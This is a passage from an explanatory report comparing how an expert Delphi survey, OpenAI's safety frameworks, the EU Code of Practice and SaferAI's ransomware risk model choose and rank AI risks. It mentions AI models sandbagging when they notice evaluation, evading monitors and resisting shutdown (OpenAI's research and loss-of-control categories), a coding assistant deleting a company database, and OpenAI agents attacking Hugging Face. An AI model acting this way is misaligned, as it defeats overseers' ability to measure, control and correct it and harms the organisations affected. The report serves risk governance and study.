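To compare discrimination with bioweapons, the researchers had to decide how much money, how many deaths and how much loss of freedom are equally bad. Their scale implies an exchange rate between money and lives that varies by level. The "substantial" level starts at one casualty or a loss of $1 million, and the "severe" level starts at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is the same rate. But the "catastrophic" level starts at one million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. A risk can therefore reach that level more easily through financial losses than through deaths.

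Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold even lower, at $10 billion, then tested the survey on six experts who explained their reasoning aloud as they answered. These experts found $10 billion too low compared with the other levels, and some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the "severe" level ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They decided that a sixth level to fill the gap would make the survey harder to complete without improving the answers much.

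Some panellists thought the new threshold was still too low. One wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. If so, this expert gave steady losses from fraud the same rating as an event that kills a million people. Another noted that the loss would count as catastrophic if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were unemployed for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

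Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The panellist's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Some of these patients would die either way, so the harm from the formula depends on whether it is compared with the alternative. The survey question, which was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the risk, didn't specify which harm to count.

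Comparing deaths with political harms is harder still. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that any comparison across kinds of harm requires such judgments, and say they adapted the best existing scales they could find, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. That is a fair defence of using a scale, but because experts could choose a level based on any kind of harm, the results don't show which kind they had in mind. The 17% for environmental harm could reflect a fear of ecological collapse or of costs above $100 billion, which would need very different responses.

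The scale also had no place for harm to AI systems, which was one of the 24 categories. The researchers told experts to adapt the column for human rights, but many found this difficult. One panellist thought it more than 99.999% likely that this risk was nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. Experts could not properly express such a view by distributing 100 points across the scale. The researchers left the category out of their main figures and warn readers not to take its low ratings as evidence that it is unimportant.

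### Overlapping categories

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Repository's categories overlap in practice, although they write that its taxonomy was designed so that no risk would belong to two categories. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while dangerous capabilities covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to both. These two risks have the highest probabilities of catastrophe, but the two figures can't simply be added because the categories overlap.

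Other categories are causes of harm rather than kinds of harm. A race between companies, for example, may lead one of them to release a system that kills people. Experts had to decide whether to count those deaths under competitive dynamics, and they did not all decide the same way. One gave governance failure a 40% probability of catastrophe because it would lead to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because other categories already covered its consequences. Both approaches are reasonable, but an average of the two has no clear meaning. The choice of approach also affects the ranking, because a cause that leads to many different harms will rank high if experts count all of them.

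Experts also interpreted the same category differently. For misalignment, some argued that AI systems have no goals of their own. One expected that by 2030 AI systems could do tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system carry out long attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each causing smaller damage by pursuing targets such as profit. One expert included a coding assistant that had deleted part of a company's database while working through its own list of tasks, which Shah and colleagues might classify as a mistake rather than misalignment. The average of about 17% therefore combines opinions about several failure scenarios.

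Saeri and colleagues chose broad categories because narrower ones would have made the survey unmanageable. Experts already had to rate each risk they knew under two scenarios and consider its effects on 7 kinds of actors and 14 industries. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the "weapons and cyberattacks" category includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary AI tool. This breadth makes the results hard to use for testing safety methods, because a method that stops the criminal may do nothing about the state, and the survey gives no separate probabilities for the two. To turn the category into failure cases, developers would have to divide it and estimate a new probability for each part.

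The overlap also matters for one of the study's most striking results. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 10% if a single event would count as a catastrophe under all 18 headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for this probability, and they warn against inferring that at least one catastrophe is likely.

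### Experts compared with forecasters

People who study AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts, and those who volunteer for a survey may be more worried still. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, where their concern may have been highest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They also acknowledge research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. They chose specialists because they believed general forecasters would not know enough to distinguish between 24 technical risks.

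There is more reason to trust the panel's comparisons between risks than its percentages, because the order of the risks would stay the same if every expert doubled every probability. But a different group rated each risk, so some of the gaps between risks may reflect who rated them. For example, the 34 people who rated environmental harm may have been more pessimistic than the 84 who said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks.

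According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, compared with the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Much of the gap could come from the definitions. The tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was one million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or an equally serious harm of another kind. The results don't show how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

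Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This question is an imperfect check because its threshold for deaths is much lower than the panel's and its threshold for financial losses is twice as high. A factor of ten is also enough to reverse the choice between methods M and N in the earlier example.

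The researchers are less cautious when they discuss policy. They write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable", and cite American guidelines on dam safety. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, makes the same argument and calls for stronger controls. But engineers can estimate a dam's risk from its structure and the record of other dams, while the panel's 10% is an average of beliefs and can refer to financial losses alone. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say that they used 10% only as a reference point, and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below it. The comparison with dams therefore adds little to the case for stricter AI rules, though that case could still be reasonable because even a much lower probability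 of a million deaths would be alarming.

### Which mitigations would work

Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which mitigations would work or what they would cost, and they say the experts' priorities reflect "perceived danger, not ... a cost-benefit analysis". The difference between the two scenarios is therefore only weak evidence of r, the share of harm that a safety method removes. In the experts' estimates, mitigations reduced the probability of catastrophe by about 60% for competitive dynamics, 45% for dangerous capabilities, 40% for power centralisation and 30% for environmental harm.

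These shares can't be attributed to any particular method, because each expert imagined their own set of policies. The largest reductions, in percentage points, were for risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Experts may have considered those risks easier to reduce, they may have known of work already under way, or the numbers may have had more room to fall. The survey can't separate these explanations. One panellist noticed that their estimates for overreliance had fallen by about five points, and wondered how much of such a change came from a bias towards round numbers.

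The large reduction for competitive dynamics deserves particular caution because the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort, and in a race the main difficulty is getting them to do so. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. The fall to 7% may therefore mean that a race would be much less dangerous if the competitors cooperated, not that they can easily be persuaded to. One expert did think that AI companies could slow a race with fairly little coordination, for example by forming a jointly owned insurer that would set minimum safety standards, but was less sure that this would work between countries.

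Saeri and colleagues suggest separate Delphi studies, one to agree on a severity scale and another to assess how effective and practical particular mitigations are. The second would be more useful for choosing between safety methods, provided the experts rated named methods against narrower scenarios. For disagreements that more rounds wouldn't resolve, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design a study together.

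## How OpenAI and the European Union chose the risks they name

The Delphi panel left its top five risks nearly tied, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs a definite list of dangers to check. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote its own list. The European Union had independent experts write one and revise it in response to comments. Both lists include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ on manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research.

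### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It replaced OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI "tracks" a capability, which means that it tests models for it and prepares safeguards in advance, if the resulting risk passes five tests:

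| Test | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | It can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | It can test for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | At least one plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm |
| Net new | The same people could not cause the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
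| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it after the event |

A risk has to pass all five tests, but the tests don't rank the risks that pass. Probability hardly matters, because "plausible" only requires a path to severe harm. A risk with a 10% chance and one with a 0.01% chance could both qualify. Severity only has to exceed the minimum.

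The net new test concerns uplift, the extra success or reach that an attacker gains from using AI. The fixed date makes the test stricter, because if OpenAI instead compared each model with the best one already on the market, each might add only a little and none would seem to create a new risk.

OpenAI can still take competitors into account later, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

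### Biological weapons and persuasion

OpenAI explains its choices only briefly, but its tests are easy to apply to biological weapons, a risk it kept. In the path to harm, someone with basic technical training uses a model's advice to make and release a known pathogen. Such an attack could kill thousands of people, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. The risk is net new if the attacker could not have carried out the attack with the tools of 2021.

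Measurability is the weakest of the five criteria here. OpenAI tests models on five stages, from the first idea to the release, including whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work or order materials online. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated tests are only proxies, and it can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials, when it needs more evidence.

OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had tracked under the first version. Persuasion also has a plausible path to harm, since a government could use models to send tailored messages to millions of voters and keep itself in power. Experiments can measure how far a message shifts people's opinions, though that is far from measuring its effect on an election result. It is debatable whether the risk is net new, because propaganda is old but a personal message for every voter used to require an enormous staff. Persuasion tends to work slowly,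 and opponents can answer it, so it may fail the last test. But if the winner of a manipulated election abolished elections, the damage could be very hard to reverse.

The clearest obstacle is severity. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so the loss of a democracy would count only if it caused such harm. The Delphi study, by contrast, put an authoritarian takeover at the second-highest level of its scale.

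In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for OpenAI to drop persuasion, which was its requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He objected that OpenAI should not be able to pass on responsibility for a model that could change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm, so severity probably mattered too. It also says that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions.

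That last reason concerns who can reduce a risk, which isn't one of the five tests. Shah and colleagues give a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of Google DeepMind's plan.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in Fortune that after the change OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company still restricts manipulation through rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. But it doesn't describe a level of persuasive ability at which any of these policies would prevent a model's release.

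### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
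|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
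| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Research categories are areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet pass all five tests. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and measurements for them and to publish summaries where feasible. There are five:

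- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, making copies and gathering resources while resisting shutdown
- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use
- undermining safeguards, for example through deception or sabotage
- nuclear and radiological weapons

The first four are about AI systems that escape or weaken human control. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a single category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI then split it and tracked only the self-improvement part, because it considered the threat models for autonomy and replication too immature.

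OpenAI sets no High or Critical threshold for a research category, but findings in one can affect the safeguards for a tracked category. For instance, if OpenAI discovers that a model with High cyber capabilities can deceive its monitors, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are sufficient even if the model deceives the monitors.

Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is true in OpenAI's table of tracked categories, which requires such safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities. OpenAI's reason is that a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long periods might bypass the monitoring that protects against every other risk. However, a separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response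 when a model reaches High in *any* tracked category, which gives OpenAI a basis for going beyond the cybersecurity requirement.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a few weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* both described the plan as a rewrite.

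No new version of the 2025 framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber threshold and linked to the 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra in the same three tracked categories, so the list of tracked risks appears unchanged. According to the model's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It is also the first model OpenAI has released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

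OpenAI has changed its practices much more. In August, it began requiring automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

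In its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI also says it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

OpenAI had planned to make these changes in a different order. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The framework also called for halting development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI paused a significant number of the model's workloads and let others continue under its strictest security rules. Whether this was consistent with the 2025 framework depends on whether those rules count as the safeguards OpenAI had to specify.

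### From six named risks to four in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter. The work took nine months, according to the chairs' statement on the final text.

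The first draft, from November 2024, named six types of systemic risk, which the law firm Akin lists in *EU AI Act in Action*. The final text, from July 2025, names only four "specified" risks that companies must always assess, as the think tank CSET explains.

| First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Specified |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Specified |
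| Inability to control powerful autonomous models | Specified, as loss of control |
| Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Specified, as harmful manipulation |
| Automated AI research and development | No longer named separately |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | No longer named separately |

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the first draft included automated research because it could greatly speed up AI development and have unpredictable results. The subject can still come up under another heading. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company complies with the Code and with a Californian law, treats self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model. That covers the most serious concern about automated research. It would be less suited to a case where people stay in control but new models appear faster than anyone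 can test them.

Manipulation stayed on the list, though possibly in a narrower form. Gilbert + Tobin's examples from the first draft include election interference, loss of trust in the media, and knowledge becoming more uniform or oversimplified. OpenAI now describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. This wording may not cover knowledge becoming more uniform, since millions of people who ask the same model the same questions may come to hold more similar views without anyone having a strategy.

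The change was larger for discrimination. A company no longer has to assess it for every model, although it must still look for risks to fundamental rights and so may have to consider it. One argument for this change is that the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to general-purpose models and not to the AI systems that companies build with them, and discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a system. But a bias in one popular model can spread to thousands of products, and each employer would see only a small part of the harm. Ziosi and colleagues noted that such harms are hard to compare with losses from cyberattacks, but this difficulty doesn't mean that the harms are smaller.

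In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that even the parts they had left unchanged were not final. They introduced the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by saying that they had reviewed stakeholders' comments on the second and refined its commitments, while keeping the Code's objectives. This general answer to the comments does not explain why they chose one risk over another.

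The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also left out key performance indicators (set measures of whether a company is meeting its commitments) in favor of stronger reporting duties. The chairs told readers not to expect indicators in the final text. Relying on reporting made it easier to keep a risk like manipulation in the code, because a company can report how it assessed the risk without having a reliable score for it.

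### The duty to look for other risks

The Code also requires companies to look beyond its four named risks, because a fixed list could omit the next serious failure. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. These can include major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

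For each systemic risk it identifies, the company must then develop scenarios of how the harm could happen. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards. CSET notes that the company must repeat the process until all the identified risks are acceptable.

A scenario can make a broad category such as "harmful manipulation" specific enough to test. A company might narrow it to a political consultant who uses the model to run 5,000 fake local accounts in the two weeks before an election. Testers could then play the consultant to find out whether the model refuses, whether monitoring detects the accounts, and how long detection takes.

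But the Code leaves most of this work to the companies. One company might write a scenario about fake accounts and another about a chatbot that slowly changes its users' opinions, so they would test their safeguards quite differently. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code. It is written for an imaginary developer and has placeholder sections for real developers to fill in.

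The duty to look for further risks has also had little visible effect at OpenAI. The company describes a structured process for identifying risks, using its own research and advice from outside experts and governments. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* names only the four risks that the Code requires: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them. Even so, the risks a regulator names are likely to get much more attention than those it asks companies to find for themselves.

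### One company with two lists

OpenAI now has two lists of risks for the same models, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties, so it includes risks the company had chosen not to track.

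| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | EU Code, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Not included; other policies cover it | Named, but without levels | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | No single category; several parts are research categories | Named, with three levels, mostly exploratory | Always assessed |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control | No longer named separately |

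The lists also set different minimums for harm. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, systemic risks include those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under the Preparedness Framework, the minimum is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would qualify under the first but not the second.

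OpenAI has made less progress on manipulation than the table may suggest. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It prefers to look for influence operations after release, and it has a good argument for doing so. A test before release can show how persuasive a model is, but not who will run a campaign or whether voters will believe it. Monitoring can reveal actual campaigns, but only once they have started, so it is of little use in deciding whether to release the model.

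OpenAI's levels for loss of control are more concrete. At the lowest, a model deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. At the middle level, it can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests, including some that monitor its written reasoning. At the highest, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI warns that these levels may change substantially, except where they concern self-improvement.

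Google DeepMind (2025) also organises its framework around levels of capability. It reserves its strictest measures for the most critical threats but starts applying safeguards before a model reaches those levels. In April 2026 it added another type of level, called tracked capability levels, in some areas. Both developers therefore set thresholds by what a model can do, without waiting for a record of actual harm.

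### What the measurability test leaves out

A company can only enforce a threshold if it can tell when a model has crossed it. Once OpenAI thought Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, it applied its strictest security rules to the model. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a small group of separately approved users. A general promise to be careful with dangerous models would have been much easier to find reasons to ignore, especially with a valuable product ready for release.

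But the requirement can also exclude harms for reasons unrelated to how serious they are. In the same post, Mowshowitz objected that the 2025 framework covers only specific risks that OpenAI can name and measure. He worried that the company would put off dealing with other risks until it was too late.

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, for example, to the research categories partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also points out that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment. Only the need for material and equipment is evidence that an attack is unlikely, since classification just explains why OpenAI can't find out how much its models would help.

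OpenAI can be flexible about measurement. It tracks the risk of self-improvement even though it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict, and it measures progress towards automated research. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the tests included finding the cause of failed experiments, writing faster programs for OpenAI's chips and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. Mowshowitz thought these tests were not enough for a full picture, but were useful alongside experience from internal use.

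Nobody knows exactly how faster research would lead to thousands of deaths, so these tests are a loose proxy for harm. OpenAI could have set a similar threshold for persuasion, based on how far a model shifts people's opinions in experiments. It could reasonably reply that self-improvement justifies a looser proxy because it affects every other risk. But then its choice of risks depends on how important it thinks each one is, as well as on what it can measure.

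A measurable ability may also become harder to measure if the model recognises the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Its scores on OpenAI's tests for the High biological threshold fell slightly, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model noticed it was being evaluated and held back. That is possible, but the evaluators also used different tests, which alone could explain the disagreement. OpenAI's framework sensibly requires evaluators to find a way around suspected sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities, but it is hard to know when to apply this rule.

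A rule can also be enforceable without measuring any particular harm. OpenAI's monitoring, introduced in August, applies to models above a general level of capability, whether the danger is a cyberattack, sabotage or something nobody has described. Staff can easily check whether a training run had a monitor and whether anyone responded to an alert within 30 minutes. Similarly, the EU requires companies to write scenarios for manipulation, and a regulator can check that these exist and are serious. Rules like these cover more kinds of failure, but complying with them shows only that a company took precautions, which may not have been enough.

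### Why a threshold is not a rank

OpenAI defines its capability levels separately for each category, and a capability threshold doesn't measure expected harm. So GPT-6.2 Astra's ratings of Critical for cyber capabilities and High for biological ones don't mean that its cyber capabilities are more dangerous.

In an invented example, a model's High biological capabilities add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would cost $2 trillion. Its Critical cyber capabilities add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of one that would cost $200 billion. The added expected harm is then

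biological: 0.05% × $2 trillion = $1 billion per year

cyber: 0.2% × $200 billion = $0.4 billion per year

The biological risk is two and a half times as large as the cyber risk, despite its lower level. If the added chance of the cyberattack were 1% instead, the cyber risk would be twice as large as the biological one, and neither rating would change.

OpenAI's requirements for the same level differ by category, which makes sense because the routes to harm differ. For a model rated High in biology, OpenAI requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse before release. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a model rated High in self-improvement, its table lists only stronger security.

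## A numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate expected harm in dollars for one kind of misuse, cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out its general method, which combines scenarios with numerical estimates. In December 2025, SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its researchers estimated what each kind costs per year without AI, then how much AI would add.

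### How SaferAI chose nine scenarios

The researchers defined an attack by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the sequence of events that leads to the harm. They considered adding the attacker's intent and the target's defences, but decided these mostly follow from the other three.

The researchers took their starting lists of actors, targets and vectors from existing work where they could. For actors, they used a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets, they grouped American and British lists of critical sectors into four types: organisations with money or valuable data, organisations of interest to spies, infrastructure such as power and water, and transport and emergency services. For vectors, they began with seven categories from an analysis of real attempts to use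 AI in attacks. But a category such as phishing covers only one step of an attack, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to define vectors that each cover a whole attack.

Five actors and four targets give 20 pairs, before adding any vectors. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also removed near-duplicates and any attack where they expected AI to give negligible uplift, which left nine scenarios.

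| | Scenario | Actor | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Redirects a company's invoice payments |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Gets in with bought passwords and threatens to publish data |
| 3 | Access broker | OC2 | Steals passwords by phishing and sells them |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Floods a company's systems with traffic |
| 5 | Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Steals and encrypts data for payment |
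| 6 | Ransomware, large company | OC3 | The same, against a better-defended target |
| 7 | Sabotage, small infrastructure | OC4 | Cuts off a regional electricity network |
| 8 | Sabotage, large infrastructure | OC4 | Cuts off part of a multi-state network |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Steals weapons designs |

Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same kind of attacker but targets of different sizes, and so do scenarios 7 and 8. The researchers paired them to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger, better-defended organisations. If it does, attacks on the larger target should grow faster than attacks on the smaller one.

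The filters affect what the results can show. The researchers kept only attacks where they expected AI to help, so it is not surprising that they found AI helped in most of them. Six of the nine scenarios involve organisations with money or data, and none involves transport or emergency services. The researchers also counted only economic losses, although they acknowledge that an attack on infrastructure could kill people.

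### The ransomware scenario without AI

In scenario 5, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. It rents ransomware from a larger criminal group and gets in through a known flaw in software that the victim has connected to the internet. It copies the victim's data before encrypting it, so it can demand payment both for unlocking the data and for keeping it private. The researchers calculate

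expected yearly loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × loss per success

The model calculates expected harm, but splits the frequency of attacks into the number of gangs and the number of attacks per gang. This separates the effect of AI bringing in new gangs from the effect of AI helping existing gangs attack more often.

They had no direct count of such gangs. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from the main operators and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then kept only the gangs that attack companies of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40% of those), and get in through software flaws (29% of those). This left about nine, which they rounded to ten, with a range from 1 to 40.

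The researchers chose 200 attempts per gang per year after comparing three estimates. Ten people probably have time for about 150. The researchers also estimated 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the number of payouts a gang might need to stay motivated. But these last two figures assume a 10% success rate, while the finished calculation gives 6.4%. At that rate, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the researchers' upper estimate of 500.

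To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. They used 11 of the 14 tactics it listed at the time, leaving out those the gang didn't need or that other steps covered. Each probability is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous one did.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target and prepare tools (two steps) | 100% each | none |
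| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%. The researchers collected evidence for each step, but the evidence rarely determines the value. For example, for administrator rights they cite a survey in which only 34% of medium-sized companies used multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password). Low use makes the step easier, but it doesn't show that 70% of attempts succeed.

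The researchers estimated the loss at about $0.8 million per successful attack. Some $650,000 of this is the cost of recovery, including lost business. The rest is an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. The total is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

As a check, the researchers calculated that all criminals who rent ransomware would earn about $600 million a year at the same rate per person. Reported ransom payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024. This suggests that the estimate of the gangs' income is about right, but the individual inputs could still contain errors that cancel out.

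An error in the number of gangs would also matter much more than an error in the average payment. The $550,000 average is a guess based on a typical payment of $106,000. If the true average were $106,000, the loss per attack would fall by only 16%, because recovery costs make up most of the loss. But with everything else unchanged, increasing the number of gangs from one to 40 would raise annual losses from about $10 million to about $410 million.

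### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Nobody has measured how an AI system's score on a hacking test affects its users' success in real attacks, so the researchers asked experts to estimate it. The researchers reviewed more than 20 benchmarks (sets of test tasks) and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people found and reported for a reward.

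The experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step if the attacker's AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Their estimates at several difficulty levels make it possible to convert a benchmark score into a probability. The researchers also asked how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack and how much each successful attack would cost.

The researchers linked each input to the benchmark that seemed more relevant. BountyBench fits the step of getting into a network quite well, because its tasks include exploiting real flaws. Other matches are much weaker. The researchers linked ransom negotiation to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an AI system could help encrypt the victim's files, but those puzzles are a poor guide to whether it could help persuade a company to pay.

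The researchers then placed existing AI systems on the difficulty scale. An agent using OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding rank 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

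The human experts had considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the researchers chose the hardest of these that ranked within the first 14. That task is 13th in their worked example but 16th in their table. If the table is right, they should have chosen the task ranked third under their rule, and the human estimates for late-2025 AI may be too high.

The researchers connected these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The attack steps, the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the losses depend on the two benchmark scores. The network calculates the chance of success from the steps, then uses that chance and the other inputs to calculate the yearly loss. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes Bayesian networks for setting limits on AI-enabled cyber risk.

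### How uncertainty passes through the model

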